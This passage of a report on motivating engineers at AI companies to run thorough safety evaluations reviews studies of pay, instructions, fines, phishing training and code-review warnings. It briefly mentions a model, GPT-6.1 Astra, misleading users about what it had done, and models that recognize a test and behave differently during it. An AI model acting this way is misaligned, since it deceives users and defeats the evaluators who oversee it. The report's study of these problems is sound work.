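Many people who build frontier models trained as researchers, so a company might be able to reward them with something other than money. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* examines whether scientists accept lower pay for jobs that let them practice open science, such as by publishing. Comparing different scientists' salaries can give the wrong answer, because the strongest candidates tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose a strong candidate can earn $120,000 with permission to publish or $135,000 without it, while a weaker candidate's only offer is $100,000 without it. Comparing the $120,000 job with the $100,000 one would suggest that permission to publish comes with higher pay, even though the strong candidate would give up $15,000 for it.

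The study avoids this problem by comparing several job offers made to each postdoctoral biologist. The offers with more science paid less, even among jobs outside universities. Since these were real offers, the result doesn't depend on scientists describing their own motives accurately.

Scientists don't all value publishing equally. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would refuse almost any price to give up publishing, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for nothing. Candidates who cared more about money wanted less in return for giving it up, while those who cared about recognition from their peers or contributing to society, thought themselves very able, or trained at top institutions wanted more.

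*The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, found that those who saw publications mainly as a way to get jobs would give them up for less extra pay than those who wanted to advance knowledge. Money can presumably replace a career advantage more easily than it can replace the satisfaction of sharing findings with other scientists.

For an AI company, this suggests letting staff publish good evaluation methods under their own names. This would cost little and appeal most to people whom a bonus might not motivate. Other researchers could also criticize the methods, which would give staff a reason to be careful. But some biology and cyber tests are too sensitive to publish in detail, and a published test becomes less useful if its answers end up in training data. Journals also reward new methods, so an engineer would have little to gain from carefully repeating an established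 test.

The reward wouldn't motivate everyone either. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry cared less about academic science than those who preferred universities, and more about salary, resources and "downstream" work, which is closer to the finished product. So many of the researchers a company hires may be as eager to launch as its product managers. All of these studies also predate the current competition for AI researchers, so how much scientists valued publishing then may be a poor guide to what they would accept now.

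### Testing as unpaid extra work

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019 about their work on responsible AI. Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations, and some risked their own advancement to do it. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models headed for deployment.

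So some employees will test a model even when they are neither required nor rewarded for it. But a company that relies on them will get tests only from the people who care most, and only when they have time. We also can't learn much from these volunteers about the colleagues who chose not to join them, and a compulsory evaluation has to work for those colleagues too.

Paying for the work and counting it in performance reviews would remove an obvious obstacle, but it is hard to decide what to count. Most interviewees said they lacked measures that captured what their work achieved. Some thought misleading measures were more dangerous than none, which fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about rewarding whatever is easiest to measure.

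Most of Rakova's interviewees wanted companies to require reviews before releasing new features. Some also wanted new operations roles in audit teams, to take over work that engineers were doing on top of their development tasks. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held later, 13 groups of four to six people discussed a fictional AI company. Several groups proposed that people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, should be able to veto a system, and that nobody should be able to overrule a decision to stop.

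People who do this work therefore ask for enforcement, even though theories of motivation tend to emphasize its drawbacks, because a compulsory review would save them from persuading every team. But only four of the 26 interviewees worked in engineering, and the workshop attracted people already interested in responsible AI. Engineers who have to wait for a reviewer who can veto a deployment might be less enthusiastic.

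Interviewees also spoke enthusiastically about the responsible AI courses that a few organizations had for new and existing employees. This is some support for education, but it doesn't show that people who took the courses tested their models any better.

### Pressure to launch

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies. Interviewees described the engineers and product managers they dealt with as mostly agreeable. Sam (a pseudonym), a former employee of a large company, said that nobody opposed her suggestions, but that teams might tell her they had no time because they had to launch.

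If that is typical, persuading engineers that the tests matter will often achieve little, because they already agree. Product managers decided whether there was time for the work, and company leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. A course for engineers can't change a schedule they don't control, so a course for product managers might do more, if they have the authority to move the launch date.

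The timing of a review affected how people reacted to it. Teams often came to the responsible-AI staff after training a model and shortly before deployment, when any serious objection meant rushed work. Gabriel, who worked on ethics at a large company, thought most of the anger came from getting major suggestions late, and that early contact would prevent much of it. Although developers can't test a finished checkpoint before it exists, the evaluators and the product team can agree months ahead on the tests, the thresholds, the computing power and what happens if the model exceeds a threshold. A bad result will then be harder to dismiss as a last-minute demand, though it will still be unwelcome.

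When responsible-AI staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers also asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often nobody could tell them. This question is easier to answer for safety evaluations, because many have a fixed threshold. Careful elicitation is harder to specify, but a company can set a minimum, such as a number of prompting strategies, a budget for further training and a comparison with a helpful-only model. Some engineers will do only the minimum, but that would still be an improvement for a team that had been trying three weak prompts.

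Some staff avoided the subject of ethics. Kate, who had worked at several companies, said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them make a better product instead. This approach works when a safety problem is also a quality problem, as it was when GPT-6.1 Astra misled users about what it had done. It would be less useful for a model extremely good at breaking into computers, because many customers would pay for that skill to test their own defenses.

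Others tried to reduce friction by making automated tools as easy to use as possible. Product teams still sometimes tried to hand all of the work to the responsible-AI staff, who knew less about the model. Separate evaluators would have the same difficulty. Ayesha, a researcher who had worked at several companies, said she needed engineers' help but couldn't ask too often without harming the relationship. Requiring the product team to assign a named engineer to each evaluation, with hours set aside for it, would make answering these requests part of that engineer's job.

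Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships this cooperation depended on. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had tried. An evaluation team that relies on a friendly engineer to fix its access to a checkpoint could lose that access when she changes teams, so it needs written procedures as well as goodwill.

### The personal risk of objecting

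Dave, another of Ali's interviewees, had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to have to act as the whistleblower if a problem appeared near a launch, and he had no protection. He also said that the people who have to tell a team not to launch are often too junior to make that decision. Sam said that asking for more brakes was "a risky thing to do" because it wasn't part of the process and she had to appeal to company leaders.

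Many interviewees thought that employees from marginalized groups faced more of this pressure. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported. In interviews with Rakova and colleagues, some people who said managers had listened to their concerns attributed this to their own seniority. A company that relies on employees to speak up will therefore hear less from junior staff, who may do much of the hands-on testing.

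Ordinary engineers report similar limits. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Widder and colleagues on software engineers' ethical concerns, which found that money worries, workplace culture and company incentives restricted engineers' power to act. Their attempts to resolve the concerns were "often psychologically taxing and ineffective". Outsiders can lack power too. In a survey of algorithm auditors that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure includes auditors with even one ignored recommendation, so it doesn't mean that organizations ignore 80% of the advice they get.

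Requiring a completed evaluation and an approval before launch can reduce the personal risk of raising concerns. The evaluator doesn't have to volunteer an objection, because the launch can't proceed until she has reported. Managers may still press her to report quickly or favorably. She could resist more easily if her own manager had no stake in the launch and the policy guaranteed a minimum testing period.

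It is hard to know how common these experiences are. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of nondisclosure agreements, legal advice or privacy concerns, and four participants refused to be recorded. The interviews may understate the risk because the most frightened employees are probably missing, or overstate it because employees with a grievance may have been keener to talk.

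### Developers who worried about security and forgot to ask for it

In interviews, people can describe good habits that they don't follow. Bappy and colleagues recruited 15 professional developers between November 2025 and January 2026 and compared what they said about security with what they did a few minutes later. The researchers first asked the developers how they kept code secure and how far they trusted AI coding assistants. Most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10, and the majority said they didn't fully trust the assistants with security-sensitive work.

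Fourteen of the developers then did a programming task with Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant, while the researchers watched. One option was a feature for updating a user's profile. The instructions didn't mention security, but a competent version has to check that the person making the change owns the profile. The paper is inconsistent about how many of the developers left security out of their first prompt, giving 14 in one passage and 12 in another.

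Only two of the 14 developers caught a security problem that the instructions hadn't pointed out. One noticed that the assistant's code took the user's identity from the submitted form, so anyone could edit another person's profile by changing a number. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and it described a kind of attack he admitted he hadn't thought of. The remaining 12 didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

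Two out of 14 is 14%, but with so few people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 43%, even if the sample had been random. It wasn't random, because the researchers recruited partly through participants' contacts. The developers also had nothing at stake. One said he was satisfied with the result for the study but wouldn't have been at work. Nobody had told them to make the code secure, so they broke no rule.

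The last difference matters for safety evaluations because engineers know they have to do them. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether they would skip a required test. It is more relevant to the quality of the test, because a rule that requires an evaluation usually doesn't specify much about elicitation, just as the programming task didn't mention security. An engineer can believe in thorough elicitation and still start with the obvious prompt, get a plausible score and stop there.

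The developers had just spent part of an hour-long session talking about security, but this apparently did little to help most of them when they started to code. A yearly lecture on the importance of safety evaluation would presumably do even less. Neither years of experience nor having started work before AI assistants became common predicted who would catch a flaw, though nobody in the group had more than five years' experience. Bappy and colleagues attribute the difference between those who caught flaws and those who didn't to specific security knowledge and the habit of asking the assistant about security.

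Such habits are easier to teach than general concern. The developer who asked whether any problems remained needed only one extra question, which would fit on a checklist. Bappy and colleagues also cite Madaio and colleagues, who found that training materials on responsible AI lean toward technical methods and checklists, while practitioners want to understand the wider social effects. Both seem useful, since a checklist can remind a busy engineer to test the helpful-only model, and a broader understanding may help her notice a danger that isn't on the list.

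Several developers had invented their own safeguards, such as limiting what an AI agent could do or writing prompt templates that covered security. Their employers didn't support these methods, so their use depended on each developer remembering them. Engineers' participation could improve the test itself as well as their attitude toward it. A company could collect the elicitation methods its engineers have found to work and build them into the standard evaluation, so that colleagues who have never heard of them would use them by default.

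AI assistants may make this problem worse. One developer said he became lazy with them and didn't always read the code line by line. Bappy and colleagues argue that developers used to consider security while writing code, but now tend to leave it until review, when they also have deadlines to meet. AI companies increasingly use AI to run and grade evaluations too. This saves engineers a great deal of work, but they still have to read enough transcripts to notice when a test has gone wrong, and they have less reason to do so when the report already looks finished.

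### Why people overstate what they will do

An engineer who says in a survey that she would always complete an evaluation may mean it, but she answers without facing the difficulties of doing one. Suppose her conviction, rewards and fear of a sanction add up to 7 in the earlier inequality. When she fills in the questionnaire, she imagines a friction of 6 and says yes. On the day of the evaluation, the access permissions fail and her manager wants an answer by evening, so the friction is 10 and she cuts the test short.

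The questionnaire also reminds the engineer of the rule. At work she has to remember it herself while thinking about other things, and the programming sessions suggest how easily she can forget. She may also answer as if she controlled her own time, when a product manager will decide how long she has. People like to think well of themselves, which may bias their answers even in an anonymous survey.

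Managers can also be unaware of problems. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director who said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been protecting his employer, but he may also have believed what he said, since a manager who never asks for a review is unlikely to learn what it would have found. A company that surveyed only its managers could wrongly conclude that its evaluations were in good order.

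### Why people may underrate sanctions

An engineer who is asked why she completes her evaluations will probably mention the danger of releasing an unsafe model before the fear of losing her job. The first reason is more flattering, and it may well be true. But a sanction can also affect what she does without her thinking about it. If the serving system has always blocked unapproved checkpoints, she has never seriously considered launching one, so she doesn't think of the block as a reason for what she does.

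Statistics can also hide the effect of a sanction. Suppose a company monitors all 100 of its engineers equally. Sixty believe in the evaluations, and 57 of them comply. Of the 40 who don't, 30 comply. A survey would show 95% compliance among believers and 75% among the rest, and analysts would attribute the difference to belief. But if only 51 of the believers and 10 of the others would comply without monitoring, total compliance would fall from 87 to 61, so monitoring accounts for the compliance of 26 engineers. The survey can't show this effect because it includes no unmonitored engineers.

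The same problem may affect Tyler and Blader's low estimate of how much incentives matter, because it comes from comparing employees with each other. If most employees face similar monitoring and penalties, the estimate could be low even if many of them would stop complying without the monitoring.

In one of their surveys, sanctions outweighed legitimacy for ordinary compliance. That is the closest match to running a required test by its deadline, which a company can check. Careful elicitation is more like what Tyler calls voluntary deference, where he expects legitimacy to matter most. The surveys are therefore consistent with a company enforcing the deadline strictly and relying on fair treatment and engineers' own convictions for the quality of the work.

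Surveys like these have another weakness when the same employee rates both her company's fairness and her own conduct. If she is happy at work, she may rate both generously, and the two will appear related even if fairness has no effect on what she does. Her conduct can also affect how fair she thinks the company is, since an employee who follows the rules gets into less trouble and may find her managers fairer.

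An AI company could reduce these problems by asking engineers about particular events. An engineer can answer "Do you consider elicitation important?" by stating a good intention, but that is harder to do with "How many elicitation methods did you try in your last evaluation, and why did you stop?" The company could compare the number of methods with its records of prompts and computing time, as long as the engineers knew about the comparison beforehand. The records can't show why an engineer stopped. Stopping because the score had leveled off is sound, but stopping because a launch meeting was about to start suggests that the company's schedule is cutting evaluations short.

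## Controlled experiments on training, instructions, pay and fines

Experiments can show what engineers would do under a different rule, which surveys can't, because the researchers decide at random who gets which rule. The experiments closest to safety evaluation involve students and freelancers writing code, developers reviewing it, and employees receiving fake phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away their passwords. None of these people was testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities, but the experiments separate causes that are hard to tell apart in interviews. Telling people exactly what you want from them worked better than most lessons.

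### Asking for security

Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to write user registration code for a social network. They asked half of the students to store the users' passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about how easy certain Java tools were to use. A careful developer stores only a scrambled version of each password, called a hash, so that a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords. None of the ten students in the second group did this. Seven of the ten who were asked for secure storage added some protection, and four of those seven scored six points on a seven-point scale, the researchers' standard for a secure solution.

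Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap. One student, whose self-rated security expertise of 23 out of 28 was the joint highest in the study, wasn't asked to store passwords securely and stored them in plain text. The student with the lowest rating, 8, was asked and scored six for security, although the registration code didn't work. In a pilot, some students knew how to protect passwords but hadn't thought anyone wanted them to, and they went back and added protection after a questionnaire mentioned secure storage.

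Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues extended the experiment to 40 students. Fourteen of the 20 who heard the request attempted a secure solution, compared with 2 of the other 20. In total, 28 students failed to deliver a secure solution, and 15 of them said they would have done better for a real employer.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this excuse in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers to write similar code and excluded one who suspected a study. Of the 21 whose job description asked for secure storage, 13 protected the passwords in their first submission, compared with 4 of the other 21. The request therefore helped people who thought they were doing real work, though the size of the effect is very uncertain because the sample was so small. The results also support the doubts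 about surveys. Thirty freelancers said afterward that they store passwords securely without being told, but 14 of them had first submitted an insecure version.

The figure of 13 is generous, because the researchers counted any hash as protection, including MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. Only 5 of the 21 freelancers who read the request scored six points with their first submission. Others used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, which one of them thought was "very tough to decrypt".

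An AI company that asks for "thorough elicitation" could expect a similar result. Its engineers would probably do more than if the rule didn't mention elicitation, and some would sincerely report a few weak prompts as thorough. Specifying a minimum set of methods would make this mistake less likely.

### One result in plain numbers

Instructions also help people who check someone else's work. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java containing two planted flaws. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5. Thirty-three reviewers received no special instructions, and the other 117 learned that the researchers were interested in security. Of those 117, 41 received only this instruction, 35 also received a checklist of 22 security questions, and 41 also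 received a checklist of seven questions that fitted the code.

In the study by Braz and colleagues, 84 of the 117 reviewers with instructions (72%) found at least one flaw, compared with 8 of the 33 without instructions (24%). Instructed reviewers were therefore about three times as likely to find a flaw. Braz and colleagues report that they were eight times more likely, but eight is a ratio of odds. The odds are the number of reviewers who succeeded divided by the number who failed, which gives 84/33, or 2.55, with instructions and 8/25, or 0.32, without them.

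At a company with 100 such reviewers, one sentence telling them to look for security flaws would raise the number who find a flaw from 24 to 72. The other 28 would still find nothing, even though the code is short and contains two well-known flaws.

The checklists added no measurable benefit. Nineteen of the 41 reviewers given only the instruction noticed the passwords in the log, as did 19 of the 41 given the short checklist. For MD5, the numbers were 25 and 28. Groups of this size could hide a modest benefit, but a large one would probably have shown up, especially since the short checklist left out everything irrelevant. Some reviewers ignored the list or read it only after finishing. Others lacked the knowledge to answer its questions; one considered MD5 and judged it a good choice.

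Evaluation checklists may therefore help less than engineers and managers might hope. An item such as "Did you try further training?" helps an engineer who knows how to do it but has forgotten to. An engineer who has never fine-tuned a model to bring out a hidden skill needs a colleague to show her how.

Only 150 of the 522 people who opened the experiment gave usable reviews. Those who stayed were presumably more patient than average, so an ordinary team may do worse.

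### Codes of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested a much more general kind of education, which was reading the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine themselves as lead developer at a fictional company and choose what they would do in 11 situations where the code is meant to guide decisions. About half saw the code, while the rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

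The code made no significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In one situation, a developer could either copy company data onto a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Most professionals (84%) chose to stay late, with or without the code, so there was little room for improvement. Opinion was more divided in other situations, but the code had no clear effect there either.

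One explanation is that the participants already agreed with the code. Of the 105 professionals, 100 thought that ethical behavior was probably or definitely important for success in an organization. Such people accept a code's principles of honesty and avoiding harm, but they still have to work out whether a particular shortcut is harmful. The comparison was also narrow, since even the control group had read a sentence about ethics. And all of the answers were intentions, which participants could state without having to act on them.

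A specific example may have influenced the students more. One of the situations resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterward had said they would write such software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing to. But the students weren't randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen, so those who follow such news may have been more scrupulous to begin with. McNamara and colleagues suggest teaching developers through notorious cases. The idea is attractive for AI companies because a model that recognizes a test and behaves differently during it poses much the same problem as the cars.

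### Phishing courses

Companies have tried training on a far larger scale against phishing. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, over eight months. Employees who clicked the link in any of ten fake phishing campaigns saw a training page, while those in a control group saw an ordinary error message. Training lowered the average click rate by only 2%. The wording of the email mattered much more, since dull emails fooled 1% to 2% of recipients and others fooled about 30%.

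Employees also took a compulsory security course each year. Those who had finished it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long before. This comparison is weaker than the one between the training pages and the error message because the hospital didn't assign the course dates at random, but it gives no support for relying on an annual lecture on evaluation.

More than half of the sessions on the training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them. Only people who failed by clicking saw the training, typically a tenth of those who received an email, so it missed everyone who happened not to fail that time. Over the eight months, however, more than half of the staff clicked at least once.

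In an earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), more than 14,000 employees of one company received fake phishing emails over 15 months. Training employees after they made a mistake did not make them more resistant and may have made them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) later found a possible reason through interviews. Some employees mistook the exercise for a real attack that the IT department had blocked, which could make them overconfident. An engineer who assumes that a separate team will catch whatever her own test misses could become careless in the same way.

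The 2024 study also explains how training can help people who don't read it. It covered 4,554 employees of a large Swiss company, who each received three fake emails. Among those who entered their details at least once, 10 of 127 in the control group fell for all three emails, compared with 1 of 151 who saw a training page and 2 of 136 who received an email warning them about their mistake but no lesson. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from the reminder and that the content added little. The effect of a reminder wears off, so a company would have to keep sending them.

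### Whether practice works better

Practising a task looks more promising than reading about it, though the evidence is thin. In the hospital study, employees who completed interactive exercises, answering questions about an example email, were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email. Among employees who completed the static pages, those who completed more of them did worse. However, people who finish an exercise when they could close the window are probably more careful than the rest, and Ho and colleagues say they can't tell whether the exercises would help everyone else.

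The phishing results also don't show whether engineers can learn to evaluate models. Avoiding a phishing email takes a few seconds of attention, and most people know roughly what to look for, whereas elicitation takes days and requires skills that many engineers don't have. A workshop would give them practice that the phishing pages couldn't. They would try to raise a model's score on an old test, then see what score an expert got from the same checkpoint. A company could test this cheaply by admitting half of its volunteers to the first workshop and the other half to one three months later, then comparing the scores the two groups elicit in the meantime.

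### Prompts built into tools

If the problem is mostly attention, a reminder seems better placed in the tool an engineer already uses than in a course. Naiakshina and colleagues' first experiment included a version of this. Half of the students in each group worked with Spring, a set of programming tools with a ready-made function for storing passwords safely. None of the five who had Spring but weren't asked for security used the function. Of the five who had Spring and were asked for security, three used it and scored six points. Only one of the five who were asked for security but didn't have Spring scored as high.

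A good tool therefore does little for people who have forgotten the problem if they must choose to use it. An active warning does more. In an online experiment by Gorski and colleagues with 53 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, cited by Naiakshina and colleagues, 73% of those who received a security warning with advice improved their insecure code.

Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, found that many public model cards fall well short of what the people who proposed such cards had in mind. They built a tool called DocML that nudges data scientists to complete the card, especially the sections on ethics, while they develop the model. A laboratory study found benefits for the quality of the documentation. Documentation is closer to safety evaluation than password storage is, because developers tend to leave it until the end. But filling in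 a section on risks is much easier than finding out what the risks are, and a nudge can lead people to write text without thinking about it.

A company could go further and make the careful option the default. The evaluation software might run the helpful-only version alongside the ordinary one unless an engineer switches off the helpful-only run and gives a reason. The students, by contrast, had to take an extra step to make passwords safer. Naiakshina and colleagues looked for a web framework that protected passwords by default and couldn't find one.

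### Pay and praise

The freelance experiment varied pay as well as instructions. At €200, 11 of 22 freelancers protected the passwords in their first submission, and at €100, 6 of 20 did. The difference could easily be chance, but Naiakshina and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove pay has no effect. Pay did influence who took the job. When the description asked for security, 14 of 20 freelancers accepted €200 but only 11 of 31 accepted €100. Many seem to have regarded security as extra work, and one asked for another €20 to add it. For salaried engineers, extra hours in the schedule may serve the same purpose as higher pay.

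The Swiss company offered some of its employees a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email. Lain and colleagues found no observable benefit. Among employees offered chocolates but no training, 123 of 480 fell for at least one email, compared with 127 of 510 in the control group. Among those who also saw a training page straight after a mistake, 23% fell for at least one email with the offer and 30% without it, so a small benefit is possible.

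The evidence that rewards do harm comes mostly from psychology laboratories. In a typical experiment, people work on an interesting puzzle, and some of them are paid for it. The experimenter then leaves the room and records how long they continue when they are free to do something else. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 such studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. Material rewards reduced this free-time activity by 0.40 standard deviations when given for working on the task, by 0.36 when given for completing it, and by 0.28 when given for doing it well. Praise increased it by 0.33. If unpaid people continued for an average of 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5, people paid for completing the puzzle would stop a little under 2 minutes sooner on average.

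The psychologists Judy Cameron and David Pierce disagreed about how common the harm is. Their 1994 review of 96 experiments found that rewards overall don't reduce people's interest, except when people expect a material reward merely for doing a task. Deci and his colleagues objected that this average mixed interesting tasks with boring ones, in which people had no interest to lose. In 2001 Cameron and Pierce, with Katherine Banko, analyzed the two kinds of task separately and found that rewards increased motivation on boring tasks. On interesting tasks, rewards reduced motivation when they were material, expected, and only loosely tied to performance.

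Deci's side still considers material rewards for high performance harmful, while Cameron's side considers them harmless or even helpful. Both sides agree that crowding out is most likely when someone enjoys a task and expects a payment just for doing it. They also agree that it is unlikely when the task is dull, or when the reward is a surprise or sincere praise.

By this reasoning, a company can safely reward engineers for rerunning old benchmarks and keeping records, since few of them do it for pleasure. A fixed bonus for each elicitation exercise is riskier, because engineers who enjoy drawing new abilities out of a model might start doing only enough to earn the bonus. Praising an engineer by name for finding a dangerous capability looks safest, provided she believes the praise is sincere.

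The laboratory experiments mostly measure what people do voluntarily after payment stops, whereas a bonus at work can continue for years and the evaluation is compulsory. If bonuses crowded out engineers' own motivation, the effect would then be on work that no rule covers, such as reading another fifty transcripts on a hunch, and it wouldn't show in the number of tests completed.

### Fines and warnings

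*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes the best-known experiment on fines, conducted at ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centers began fining parents who were more than ten minutes late 10 shekels, a small sum compared with the monthly fee. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed at the higher level when the centers dropped the fine 12 weeks later. The four centers without a fine had no comparable increase.

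Before the fine, parents may have felt that arriving late imposed on the teacher, whereas afterward they could regard it as a cheap service they had paid for. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents might have feared some unknown penalty until the fine showed them that the worst the center would do was charge them 10 shekels.

An AI company could repeat the mistake by charging a team's budget for every day an evaluation is late. The charge would be trivial for a team with an important launch, and its manager could pay it without feeling guilty. A much larger charge might deter her, as Becker's model predicts, but the experiment tested only a small one. A gate avoids the problem if nobody can pay to get through it.

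Some penalties do reduce the behavior they target. In the Swiss phishing study, employees in the warning group who fell for an email received a message the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that training would be compulsory if it happened again. Of these employees, 14.0% went on to fall for two emails, compared with 23.6% in the control group. Unlike the 10-shekel fine, the warning put no price on the mistake, and knowing that a manager has read such a warning is unpleasant in a way that paying a small fine is not.

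It is impossible to say how much of this was due to fear, because the control group never learned that they had made a mistake, while the warning group got a reminder as well as a threat. Lain and colleagues favor the reminder as the explanation. A better test would send a third group the same message without the threat or the copy to the manager. The six weeks of emails also did not show whether employees came to resent the warnings, a harm that Tyler would expect. Heavier sanctions are hard to randomize inside a company, and the better experiments on them concern government inspections of workplaces.

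### Differences from work at an AI company

These tasks were short. The students had one working day, and the freelancers took about three days on average. The phishing studies lasted longer, but each judgment took only a few seconds. People who notice an instruction during an experiment may stop noticing it by the twentieth checkpoint of the year. The theory of normalization of deviance concerns years of such repetition, and no experiment here lasted long enough to test it.

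None of the participants had to delay a launch either. Freelancers who had to add security afterward needed a median of only about three hours. The client who asked for security also wanted it, whereas an engineer may have a written policy that requires thorough testing and a manager who wants it done by Friday. None of the experiments above tested conflicting instructions like these. The pilot for the first password study came closest, by accident. The researchers told seven participants to expect four or five hours of work, and those who ran over became frustrated and gave up, leaving code that was insecure or didn't run. The researchers discarded the results and allowed eight hours. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a clear instruction is much less effective when the schedule is too tight.

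The experiments also tested people one at a time. In a real team, each reviewer may be less careful because someone else is also checking. Three reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study who had no instructions said that finding the flaw wasn't their responsibility, even though they were working alone. People in a group would presumably be even more likely to leave it to someone else.

Finally, the participants in the coding studies wrote or reviewed code without the AI assistants that now produce much of it. Among the 40 students, everyone who stored passwords securely had copied the code from somewhere. Today an assistant would supply that code and probably wouldn't suggest MD5, which should reduce mistakes caused by missing knowledge. The assistant would still need to be asked for security, and most of the developers whom Bappy and colleagues watched left it out of their first prompt. A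 company could put the request in the assistant's standing instructions so that engineers don't have to remember it, but it is unknown whether this would work as well as telling the engineer.

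## Records from software companies

Software companies have years of records on how engineers respond to security and reliability requirements at work. Most published figures come from the people who built the tools or ran the programs being measured, and outsiders have checked only a few of the figures.

### Warnings that engineers ignored

Facebook looks for bugs with Infer, a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it. At first, Infer ran every night on the whole Android app. Its developers assigned 20 to 30 of the warnings to the engineers who seemed best placed to deal with them, and the engineers fixed almost none. The developers then ran Infer whenever an engineer submitted a change for review and showed the warnings as comments on the code. The fix rate rose to over 70%, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019).

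The nightly list and the code review comments came from the same analysis and had the same share of false alarms. Facebook's engineers explained that a warning from the nightly list made them drop their current problem and work their way back into an old one. During code review, they already had the code in mind. A nightly warning could also go to someone who had never worked on that code, whereas a comment on a new change goes to the person who wrote it.

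The first sample was small, but if engineers fixed one warning out of 25, the true fix rate was probably no higher than about 20%, so chance can't explain the difference. Some of the difference may be due to the warnings themselves, because Infer's comments in code review covered only new problems. In a survey at Google, engineers considered 74% of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21% of those found in code already in use. Testing has often already caught the serious bugs in older code, so some of the warnings Facebook's engineers ignored may not have been worth fixing.

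Code review also involves some pressure. Google's reviewers typically withhold approval until the author has dealt with every comment, including automated ones. If Facebook's reviewers did the same, part of the 70% came from mild enforcement rather than lower friction.

Google had failed with a similar tool, FindBugs, three times. In 2006 it put the warnings on a dashboard that few engineers used. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings and fixed 640 of them, or 16%. The FindBugs team then tried showing the warnings in code review, but false alarms made engineers lose confidence in the tool. Each engineer could also filter the warnings, so colleagues saw different lists. Google gave up on this version in 2011, which suggests that showing warnings in the right place isn't enough if engineers don't trust the tool.

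*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a later approach that worked, in which warnings appear in code review with a "Not useful" button. If engineers click it more than about 10% of the time, Google turns off the check until its author improves it. In January 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, while "Not useful" got 250 clicks.

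Google also used the complaints to explain its rules better. About once a week, an engineer reported that a check on text formatting was wrong. The check was right every time, but engineers didn't know that the function accepted only one kind of placeholder. The team added this fact to the warning, which educated the engineers who needed it, and the complaints stopped.

Google found that engineers ignored compiler warnings, so its most reliable checks produce errors that stop the code from compiling. It proposed fixes for all the existing cases before turning these errors on, and only 2% of the engineers who received such fixes reacted negatively. Sadowski and colleagues write that management typically doesn't require engineers to use static analysis, but an engineer can't ignore code that won't compile. Google's engineers evidently tolerate strict enforcement when the check is accurate and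 someone else has done most of the cleanup.

AI companies can't copy all of this, because Infer takes about 15 minutes and elicitation can take days. But they could do some of the smaller steps earlier. The software that saves a checkpoint could immediately show the engineer which evaluations the checkpoint will need, and the evaluation software could reject a misconfigured benchmark before the run starts.

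Google's "Not useful" button would be risky for safety evaluations, since a hurried team has a reason to click it when a test finds something dangerous. Facebook handles security warnings more cautiously. Its tool for finding security flaws, Zoncolan, comments on a code change only when the warning is very likely to be right. Less certain warnings go to an on-call security engineer, who can block the change. In six months, Zoncolan prevented 211 severe flaws during code review and found 122 in existing code. An AI company could send ambiguous test results to a separate evaluator instead of letting the product team dismiss them.

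### Microsoft's compulsory reviews

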